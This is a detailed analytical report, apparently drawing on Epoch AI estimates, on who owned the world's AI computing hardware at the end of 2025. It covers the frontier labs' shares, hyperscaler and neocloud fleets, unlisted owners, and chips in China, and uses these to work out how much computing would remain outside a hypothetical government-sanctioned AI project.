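| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | a rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | known chip counts at two sites |

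OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's mix averages around 890 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.7 million H100e in total at the end of 2025. The main risk is that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads, which would make this estimate too high. Epoch gives that a 10 percent chance. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025,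 gives 1.64 million H100e, which is reassuring because the two methods use mostly different evidence.

The Anthropic estimate starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Because OpenAI had a motive to make a competitor look small, Epoch widens the estimate's uncertainty interval. Press reports put Anthropic's spending at only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which fits poorly with the memo. Anthropic may have spent less relative to its capacity because it added much of that capacity late in the year, or because over half of its computing probably ran on Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips.

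For Google DeepMind the difficulty is an internal one. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69 percent was running. Its chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's computing for machine learning serves Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35 percent of the cloud half, through business customers who use Gemini, and 57 percent of the other half:

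DeepMind = 4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Only the equal division between cloud and everything else comes from Google. Epoch puts DeepMind's overall share at 32 to 67 percent and says the estimate involves significant guesswork.

The Meta figure has the same weakness. Epoch assigns slightly over half of Meta's running chips to its AI laboratory, calls the split "pretty rough", and adds about 90,000 H100e for rented capacity. Computing at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's laboratory (formerly xAI), is much easier to estimate because nearly all of it was in two data centers near Memphis whose chip counts the company has largely disclosed. Epoch's technical documentation lists 635,000 H100e for SpaceXAI and the announcement lists 615,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

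### The outside share under different projects

If a project controlled only the computing that OpenAI uses, the share outside in December 2025 would have been

1 − 1.74 ÷ 16 ≈ 89 percent

The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last row compares chips owned with chips sold, because it uses Epoch AI's estimate that the five hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing in the fourth quarter of 2025.

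| What the project controls | Its computing (million H100e) | Outside, one-quarter lag | Outside, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No existing chips | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's computing | 1.74 | 89% | 85% |
| All five developers' computing | 6.13 | 62% | 49% |
| Everything the hyperscalers own | 14.2 | 29% of chips sold | 29% of chips sold |

The share of AI computing left outside the project differs by 60 percentage points depending on whether the project includes only OpenAI or takes over the hyperscalers. Measurement error changes the share much less. Across the 90 percent interval for OpenAI's computing, the share outside an OpenAI-only project ranges from 86 to 92 percent of a stock of 16 million. For a project combining the five developers, the share is roughly 53 to 67 percent if the errors in their estimates are independent and so partly cancel.

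The lag seems to matter more for a merger of all five, but the 49 percent in the table overstates its effect. Epoch already assumes, in its figures for DeepMind and Meta, that some of their parents' chips are not yet running. If the lag were two quarters, those two developers would also have had less computing. On that basis, the five would have used about 5.6 million H100e, leaving 53 percent of the 12 million outside. Josh You concluded in May that the five probably had less than half of the world's computing, which holds under either lag, though only narrowly under the longer one.

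The terms of a merger could affect the outside share as much as any of this. If Google and Meta joined as whole companies, instead of contributing only their frontier laboratories, the merged project would control up to 8.7 million H100e of running chips, minus whatever Anthropic already rents from Google. At least 46 percent would remain outside. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their 2.9 million H100e. If the project lost those chips when the contracts ended and did not replace them, the outside share would rise from 62 to 80 percent.

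There is a similar doubt about the chips that cloud companies use to run the developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for this computing, so Epoch counts it as Anthropic's. Epoch leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could increase OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Including them would raise OpenAI's computing to about 2.2 million H100e and lower the outside share from 89 to 86 percent. Whether a sanctioned project would control those chips presumably depends on the contract with Microsoft. In any case, Microsoft would be running frontier models on hardware outside the project.

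Gaps in the sales data matter most for the largest project, a government takeover of the hyperscalers. That project would have left 5.8 million H100e outside, or 29 percent of the stock Epoch counts. If the designers that Epoch leaves out supplied 10 percent of the world's stock, and hyperscalers owned none of their chips, the outside stock would be about 8 million H100e, or 36 percent. That is an upper limit, since Meta and Microsoft certainly own the custom chips they designed. If the government also took over SpaceXAI's data centers, the outside share would fall from 29 to about 26 percent.

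Even a small percentage can be a lot of hardware. If the hyperscalers still held 71 percent in September 2026, a takeover then would have left around 12 million H100e outside the project. Assuming the more pessimistic lag, that is about as much as the whole world had running nine months earlier.

### What the other chips do

Assuming the one-quarter lag, about 9.9 million H100e were running outside the five frontier laboratories at the end of 2025. A good part of this was probably used to choose which advertisements and social media posts to show people. Meta trains its recommendation systems, which are large transformer models, on thousands of GPUs. Industry commentators quoted by Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. Google has an advertising business of similar size. It also runs search, translation, maps and self-driving cars, and rents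 chips to outside customers.

Subtracting the laboratories' shares from their parents' running chips leaves about 1.8 million H100e at Google and 0.8 million at Meta. Some of Google's remainder was rented to Anthropic and so belongs in Anthropic's total. More than 7 million H100e remain at other companies and institutions. Epoch AI does not divide this up, but lists likely uses: smaller developers of language models, services that run open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. It also notes that Microsoft and Amazon may have large frontier efforts, so some of the 7 million may be used for work that a sanctioned project would be meant to monopolize.

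The division between frontier and other uses is based on how the chips were used in December 2025, which may be a poor guide to how they could be used. Meta uses a fleet of Nvidia and AMD chips for both, and it shifted its priorities sharply toward frontier AI during 2025. A government that left "recommendation" hardware alone would therefore be relying on its owner to keep using it for recommendations. Shutting the hardware down would be expensive, because recommendation systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year at Meta alone.

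### Whether the leading developers will absorb the rest

A merger of laboratories would look much more effective if those laboratories came to use most of the world's chips. Josh You argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may be heading that way. In his illustration for Epoch AI, the two start with 20 percent of the world's computing and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples:

share after *t* years = 20 percent × (4 ÷ 3)^t

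Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. The growth rates come from only a couple of years of data, and You calls the projection naive. OpenAI's computing quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster.

Later evidence mostly supports the direction. By the September estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.9 million H100e, or 18 percent of a running stock of 16 million. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, close to its total for all of 2025. Outside forecasts collected by Epoch put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that would give each roughly four times the computing it had a year before.

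If both companies reached those levels, they would have about 11.7 million H100e. Roughly 40 million had been sold worldwide by September, so with a one-quarter lag, about that many would be running. The two companies' share would be about 29 percent, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The increase is larger than in You's illustration because the world's stock now seems to be growing more slowly than threefold.

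The two companies' growth may slow as well. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, and its computing perhaps 3.3-fold if chips kept improving at the recent rate. The ratio of that growth to the world's 2.5-fold growth is again about four to three. If the two companies together grew at that rate, their share of the world's computing would rise from 29 percent at the end of 2026 to more than half in late 2028 and more than 80 percent in 2030. So "within years" seems to describe the trend fairly, but a merger of the two before 2028 would probably still leave most computing outside.

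Suppliers are at least making plans on this scale. Under an April 2026 agreement, Anthropic will have access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms are partnering to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Together the two companies had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Adding 20 gigawatts would make their power capacity grow about 1.9-fold a year and, with better chips, their computing about 2.6-fold a year. That would only match the growth of the world's AI computing. But the two companies also buy capacity from other suppliers, so if the Broadcom plan goes ahead, it is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

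Money is the main reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The hyperscalers build much of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so financial strain on them would slow the growth of both the laboratories' computing and the world total. The laboratories could still gain share by outbidding other users, and may already be doing so. GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent in 2026 by May, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for model-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But advertising businesses can pay high prices too, and demand for open-weight models may also be rising quickly.

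Once the laboratories used nearly all the available AI computing, their computing could grow only as fast as the industry built chips. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. For computing to keep quadrupling from there, spending would have to more than double every year. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

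Deals between the developers can also change who uses which chips without changing the combined total. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centers, which moved about 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The deal was a large gain for a project built around Anthropic alone but made no difference for a merger of all five developers.

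The amount of hardware outside the laboratories could grow even as their share rises. At the end of 2025, about 13 million running H100e were outside OpenAI and Anthropic. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, that figure will more than double to about 28 million a year later, while the outside share falls from 82 to about 71 percent. A merger of the two would then have a stronger lead over everyone else than it would have had at the end of 2025.

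## Who holds the data-center chips

The five hyperscalers owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned another 7 percent. A government that wanted to supervise most of the outside stock could therefore cover much of it by dealing with seven American companies. Roughly 17 percent, more than 3 million H100e, belonged to owners whom nobody has fully listed.

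| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| Chinese companies (official purchases) | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 | 17% |

The estimates are Epoch AI's, except for the last row, which is what remains after subtracting the others. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are less reliable than the rest because they come secondhand from *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), a Network World news article about Epoch's work. However, those three figures add up to about 7 million H100e, which matches what is left of the hyperscalers' 71 percent share after subtracting Google and Meta.

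### Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers

Google and Amazon kept nearly all the chips they designed, so the owners of those chips are easy to identify. Nvidia sells to many customers and doesn't publish what each one buys. But it tells investors roughly how much of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, and Epoch AI builds its ownership estimates around those statements.

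For much of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50 percent of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch takes the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia instead attributed slightly over 50 percent to "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant the top five customers. Those five include Meta, and together they had probably accounted for 60 percent or more earlier in the year, so their share of Nvidia's sales had dropped noticeably.

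In January 2025 Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Data-center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, so Microsoft accounted for somewhat more than 21 percent of data-center sales (19 divided by 0.88), assuming it bought no gaming cards.

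Epoch AI checked these shares against capital spending. If Meta had kept buying 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center products in 2025, those purchases would have been a shrinking part of its capital spending. That seems wrong, because Meta's spending was rising quickly, presumably because of AI, so Epoch AI raised its share to about 13 percent. Microsoft's spending was roughly consistent with its existing share. The check is much less useful for Google and Amazon, because both also spend heavily on data centers for their own chips, and Amazon spends heavily on warehouses too.

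Few analysts cover Oracle's purchases, so Epoch's estimate for Oracle depends more heavily on capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half as much as Meta, which would suggest that it accounted for about 6 percent of Nvidia's sales. But Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital on equipment, so Epoch chose 7 to 8 percent. That would mean Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Its largest site, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 installed by September. It is plausible that half of the purchases went to Abilene, because the site serves OpenAI, Oracle's biggest cloud customer.

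The last step corrects for volume discounts. A company that pays less per chip gets more chips than its share of revenue suggests. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, then

hyperscaler's chips per dollar ÷ average chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than neoclouds. With *h* at one-half, the ratio of chip share to revenue share is between 1.03 and 1.06, so a company that supplied 21 percent of the revenue would have received about 22 percent of the chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

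The biggest weakness is the age of the analysts' figures. Most date from 2024 or early 2025, yet Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch therefore had to extrapolate the shares for most of the stock and adjust them to match Nvidia's statements and the companies' spending. The five hyperscalers' combined total is probably sound, because Nvidia's disclosures constrain it. Each company's share is less certain, especially Amazon's and Google's, which Epoch puts at about 9 percent each. Such errors would matter for a project built around one of the companies, but hardly at all for a government takeover of all five.

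Some figures still in circulation are also out of date. Until April 15, 2026, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it did not subtract them from the "Other" category. The mistake inflated "Other" and the world total by about 1 million H100e (Epoch AI, 2026). An Epoch AI newsletter's estimate that hyperscalers hold about two-thirds of the world's computing power seems to use the uncorrected data. Adding the 1 million H100e back to the total lowers their share from 71 to about 68 percent, close to the newsletter's figure.

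### The hyperscalers' growing share

Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates the TPUs' capacity at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. A count of the world's AI chips based only on Nvidia's sales records would omit about four-fifths of Google's holdings. But TPUs should have been unusually easy to account for at the end of 2025, when Google still owned practically all of them.

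Anthropic owned almost no hardware in 2025, but in late 2025 and early 2026 it ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own directly. Deliveries were to reach one gigawatt in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the year's expected TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, those chips would come to about 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave held at the end of 2025.

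Meta and Microsoft hold AMD chips as well as Nvidia's. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, and Microsoft bought about 30 percent. Epoch AI treats both figures as high-end estimates, since it would be unusual for two buyers to take so much of a product. The figure of 2.3 million H100e for Meta is a slight underestimate because it leaves out the hundreds of thousands of chips Meta designed itself. Epoch notes that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer chips of their own design than Google or Amazon.

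The five companies' combined share rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of the rise may come from gaps in the records. They omit TPUs from before 2023, which would have been a larger part of Google's stock in early 2024 than at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the division is for the end of 2025, and it is hard to tell whether the hyperscalers' share kept rising in 2026. Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January. But Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the five hyperscalers' capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter, 118 percent more than a year earlier. Epoch also found that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, although some of those chips presumably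 went to Anthropic. A large drop in the hyperscalers' share therefore seems unlikely.

SpaceXAI's figure of 0.55 million H100e is not quite comparable with the others because it counts chips running at the company's two Memphis data centers, while the hyperscaler estimates count chips sold. It probably leaves out some chips that SpaceXAI had received but not yet switched on, but it includes the part of Colossus 2 that outside investors own.

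### Working out CoreWeave's fleet from its electricity

CoreWeave discloses more about its hardware than the hyperscalers do, and Epoch AI has used those disclosures to reconstruct CoreWeave's fleet. The same approach could work for other companies, or for an inspector who had access to a site's power records but not to its chips.

To sell shares to the public in 2025, CoreWeave had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator. The filing gave the company's GPU count and power capacity at the end of each year.

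| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 |

Epoch assumes the power figures cover servers and other computing equipment but not cooling. CoreWeave's average in 2022 was 588 watts per GPU, which suggests a mix of older and smaller chips. In 2023 the average was 1,321 watts, far too high for a fleet still made up mostly of those chips. CoreWeave had ordered $100 million worth of H100s in 2022, so Epoch treats every GPU it added in 2023 as an H100.

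The 2024 figures give a better estimate of the power each H100 needs:

(360 − 70 megawatts) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000 GPUs) ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

The OpenAI estimate's figure of about 1,450 watts per chip comes from specifications instead (1,275 watts per chip for an H100 server, times 1.14 for networking and other equipment). The two methods give nearly the same result.

In 2025 CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts but continued to report power, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. To estimate which chips used the additional 490 megawatts, Epoch assumed, as it had for OpenAI, that the new chips matched the mix of Nvidia's recent sales, though here it excluded chips made for China. It assumed a lag of one quarter between sale and installation, but shortened this to about five weeks for the end of the year because CoreWeave had sped up its installations and storing chips that cost $30,000 to $40,000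 each would have been very expensive.

The assumed mix of chips matters a lot because Blackwells provide much more computing power per megawatt. The 260 megawatts that CoreWeave added in the fourth quarter would have supported about 177,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, and about 316,000 if they were all B200s, a Blackwell model. An estimate of computing capacity based only on power use could therefore be off by nearly a factor of two.

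With the Nvidia mixture, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025 and finished the year with 497,000, equivalent to 781,000 H100e. The 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e seems too narrow, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that CoreWeave, which specializes in AI, received new chips sooner than other customers.

CoreWeave's revenue provides a fairly independent check on the estimate of its fleet. Epoch assumed that the company rented out 80 percent of its capacity, at $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for a Blackwell. On those assumptions, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave actually earned. A comparison with the Abilene site also supports the estimate, though it is less independent. Abilene has 864 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e.

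CoreWeave must also have owned some chips that it hadn't installed. Epoch estimates these from the company's construction plans for early 2026 and raises the total to 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. Its write-up also gives an intermediate figure of 79,000 GPUs in storage, but the total leaves room for fewer than 25,000. The discrepancy is small relative to CoreWeave's total, but the chips in storage would be the easiest to move before an inspection.

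The company planned to double its power capacity to about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At the 1,100 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt typical of Blackwell chips, it would then have 1.7 to 1.8 million H100e in operation, 2.2 to 2.3 times as much as a year earlier. The world's stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so even the largest neocloud may be losing share.

### The owners nobody has listed

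The "Everyone else" row of the table comes from simple subtraction, in millions of H100e:

20 − 14.2 (hyperscalers) − 1.0 (Chinese companies) − 0.85 (CoreWeave) − 0.55 (SpaceXAI) = 3.4

Counting only Nvidia's chips gives almost the same result. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. The hyperscalers owned around 60 percent of that, and official buyers in China about 0.4 million. Subtracting these holdings and those of CoreWeave and SpaceXAI leaves about 3.4 million, plus a small number of AMD chips. Each of these inputs is uncertain by several percent, so the data can't narrow the remainder much beyond a range of 3 to 3.5 million.

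Chips smuggled into China must be subtracted from this category, because Epoch assumes that smugglers obtained them through server makers and small Asian cloud companies, not from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceXAI. Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled total, 660,000 H100e, would be about a fifth of the unlisted hardware, leaving around 2.7 million H100e with other owners.

Epoch AI thinks most of the unlisted Nvidia chips may belong to neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. But CoreWeave has cited an estimate that is difficult to reconcile with this, that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 owned less than 0.85 million H100e, and neoclouds could hold a majority of the 3.4 million only if about another million belonged to even smaller companies, or to ones in Asia and the Middle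 East. CoreWeave has an interest in appearing dominant, and the comparison may use revenue or power instead of chips. Still, it suggests that many of the unlisted chips belong to owners other than the well-known neoclouds.

Tesla, one of the few other owners with a published figure, told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025, mainly for self-driving cars. The rest of the category includes smaller AI developers, scientific laboratories and companies that buy chips to keep their data private. Subtracting 0.85 million H100e for the next 15 neoclouds, 0.66 million for smuggled chips and 0.12 million for Tesla leaves nearly 1.8 million H100e. That is slightly more than all the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and nobody has published a list of its owners.

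Unpublished sales records could help show who holds the chips. Nvidia told investors that it estimates its indirect customers' purchases from order information, internal sales data and other sources. A government could demand those records, along with those of the server makers that deliver the finished machines. They would be much more informative than anything a researcher can infer from financial reports, but they would show only the first buyer, not any later resale.

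The ownership estimates exclude Nvidia's inventory, which was $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. A sanctioned project with government backing could presumably claim these chips before other buyers got them.

### States and universities

About 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that increase a country's own AI capacity. Nvidia sold roughly 8 million H100e that year, so 15 percent of that would be about 1.2 million, more than a third of the unlisted stock.

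According to Epoch AI, though, governments typically promote sovereign AI projects, while companies own them. These companies are often neoclouds from outside the United States. Nvidia has said that its sovereign AI customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands may be on the list partly because Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, and Nscale is a British company. Sovereign AI therefore overlaps heavily with neoclouds, and adding the two together would count many chips twice.

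Individual systems follow the same pattern. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's tally of publicly known Nvidia clusters, lists 10,000 Blackwell chips at a Munich site owned by Deutsche Telekom. The AI developer Mistral owns a 13,800-chip cluster in France. In South Korea, the internet company Naver has 4,000 Blackwells and SK Telecom has about 1,000.

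Publicly owned supercomputers are small by comparison. Germany's JUPITER, the largest European public machine in Air Street Press's tally, has 23,536 GH200 chips, each containing one H100-class processor. CoreWeave alone had the equivalent of 36 JUPITERs. The tally also includes Alps in Switzerland, Isambard-AI in Britain, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and Jean Zay in France. Even if all six machines had been as large as JUPITER, they would have had about 141,000 H100e in total, or 0.7 percent of the world's stock.

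Missing data are unlikely to change this picture much. Air Street Press found 460,904 installed chips of the Hopper generation, about 12 percent of the 4 million that Nvidia says it has shipped. Most of the missing chips are probably privately owned, because national supercomputing centers usually publish exact counts and companies seldom do. Secret military or intelligence clusters are an exception, and no public tally would include them.

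The chips in US national laboratories are harder to count because they are a version of AMD's MI300 designed for scientific computing, and Epoch assigns all chips of that version to unlisted owners. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is due to get two machines, Solstice and Equinox, with 110,000 Blackwells between them. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, they would have 275,000 H100e, nearly 12 times as much as JUPITER but slightly less than SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 alone.

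Some planned state-backed projects are far bigger. HUMAIN, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has announced up to 600,000 GB300s, which would add 1.5 million H100e at the same 2.5 H100e per chip. South Korea has a national program for 260,000 Blackwells, which would add 650,000 H100e. Most such plans were still only announcements in July 2026. Among the systems that Air Street Press tracks, owners had installed about 100,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, were installing 309,000, and had announced another 1.66 million. If HUMAIN built everything it has announced, it would own more AI computing than Oracle did at the end of 2025.

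Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for universities. Research papers often name their hardware, which indirectly indicates what academics use. For 2026, Air Street Press projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 (a chip from 2020), 9,823 of the H100 and H200, and 6,557 of the RTX 4090 (a consumer graphics card). Company researchers also publish papers, and many academics rent chips or share national machines, so these counts are a poor measure of how much hardware universities own. But they suggest that much of what academics can get is old or modest. An A100 counts for only about a third of an H100, so even a sizable university cluster may come to very few H100e.

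Public laboratories and universities matter more to a sanctioned project for the people who work there than for their chips. Confiscating their machines would add perhaps 1 percent to the project's computing power and deprive climate scientists, physicists and many AI researchers of their main tools. A publicly funded machine with a known operator and a published chip count would also be among the easiest to supervise.

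### Countries and jurisdiction

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. It estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, about 10 percent to China (including China's own chips), and the remaining 18 percent to other countries.

China's share was higher, at 15 percent, in Epoch AI's database of large computing clusters in May 2025. The database misses hardware in both countries. Chinese companies are secretive about theirs, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. But a great deal of American hardware is also missing, and the US share has been growing, so China's true share may not be above 15 percent. Customs records cover small installations as well as large ones, so they are probably the better guide to national shares, except where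 smugglers have falsified them.

According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, only 32 countries have data centers suitable for advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations worldwide use for AI work. Many of the 32 countries therefore host hardware that foreign companies control.

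The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned about 78 percent of the world's AI computing power, but only 72 percent of the world total was in the United States. These seven companies therefore had at least 6 percent of the total, or 1.2 million H100e, in other countries. The true amount is probably larger, because the 72 percent also includes chips that Tesla, smaller neoclouds and public laboratories own. The 6 percent figure is approximate because the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

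If a US government project seized every AI chip on American soil, about 28 percent of the world's stock would remain outside it, including the chips in Microsoft's European data centers. If it instead took over the five hyperscalers worldwide, 29 percent would remain outside, including the chips in CoreWeave's Texas data centers. Doing both, and also taking over CoreWeave's and SpaceXAI's foreign sites, would leave at most about 22 percent outside. Every country where these companies have data centers would have to cooperate, or at least not resist.

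An American company has to obey orders from the US government, but its data center in Norway is subject to Norwegian law, and only Norwegian police can enter it by force. If the two governments disagreed, the company might be unable to comply with both. The US could order it to cut off remote access to the chips. Norway could respond by seizing the building, and would then have the hardware, though perhaps not the software or staff to run it well.

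The owner of the chips often does not own the building. At Abilene, Oracle is buying the chips, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site or part of it, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* reports an estimate by Synergy Research Group that hyperscalers lease about 40 percent of their data-center capacity, including capacity not used for AI. An inspector might therefore need permission from a landlord as well as the chips' owner.

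When the owner and the customer are in different countries, more governments can be involved. Oracle rents AI computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, reportedly from data centers outside China. The host country can inspect the building and the United States can give orders to Oracle, while China has authority over ByteDance but not over the hardware. If Oracle ended the contract, ByteDance would lose the computing power immediately, without anyone finding or moving a chip.

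A government can also claim jurisdiction over a chip because of its origin. American export rules restrict where Nvidia's chips may go, whoever owns them. The US government has also warned that customers who use Huawei's Ascend chips could face "substantial criminal and administrative penalties", on the grounds that Huawei violated controls on chipmaking equipment. The warning applies even when neither the chip nor the customer is American. Epoch AI thinks this legal risk may have deterred foreign buyers, although Huawei's chips also compete poorly where customers can buy Nvidia's. A US-led sanctioned project could try to extend the same approach to chips already abroad, but it would be asking other countries to give up hardware they had bought legally.

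## Chips in China and chips acquired by smuggling

If a US-led project went ahead without China, it would have no authority over the AI chips there. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies had officially acquired just over 5 percent of the world's stock of AI chips, or a little more than 1 million H100e, less than half of what Meta owned. Smugglers had probably brought in about another 3 percent, though that figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

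### What Chinese companies bought, made and rented

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives the most detailed breakdown. The article takes many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

| Source of the computing power | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 701 |
| Nvidia, bought legally | 441 |
| Other Chinese chip designers | 204 |
| AMD, bought legally | 22 |
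| Smuggled | 452 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026 |

Without the smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.4 million H100e. That is somewhat more than Epoch's figure, mainly because ChinaTalk includes nine smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head.

Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in 2025 because Nvidia's legal sales stopped. Chinese companies could buy the A100 freely until October 2022, when the US government restricted it and Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections between chips. The government restricted those a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before the United States began requiring a license for them in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted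 H20 imports.

Counting in H100e understates China's position for some purposes because of the H20. This chip has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models, but the 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e. If each counted as one H100, China's official holdings would nearly double, to about 2.6 million H100e. The measure may overstate Huawei's chips, since their software is less mature than Nvidia's and they probably achieve less of their rated speed.

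Huawei's chips are also not entirely domestic. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) that reached Huawei through shell companies after US rules had forbidden it. ChinaTalk's count of Huawei chips, 600,000 with one die each and 650,000 with two, would have required about 1.9 million dies. By number alone, these TSMC dies could have supplied nearly all of Huawei's stock, although the Chinese manufacturer SMIC certainly made some of the dies in it.

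Rented computing power is the largest and least certain entry in the table, at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. US export controls generally allow such rentals, and much of the capacity is in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's 5 percent figure excludes rented chips because they are already counted in the holdings of Oracle and their other foreign owners.

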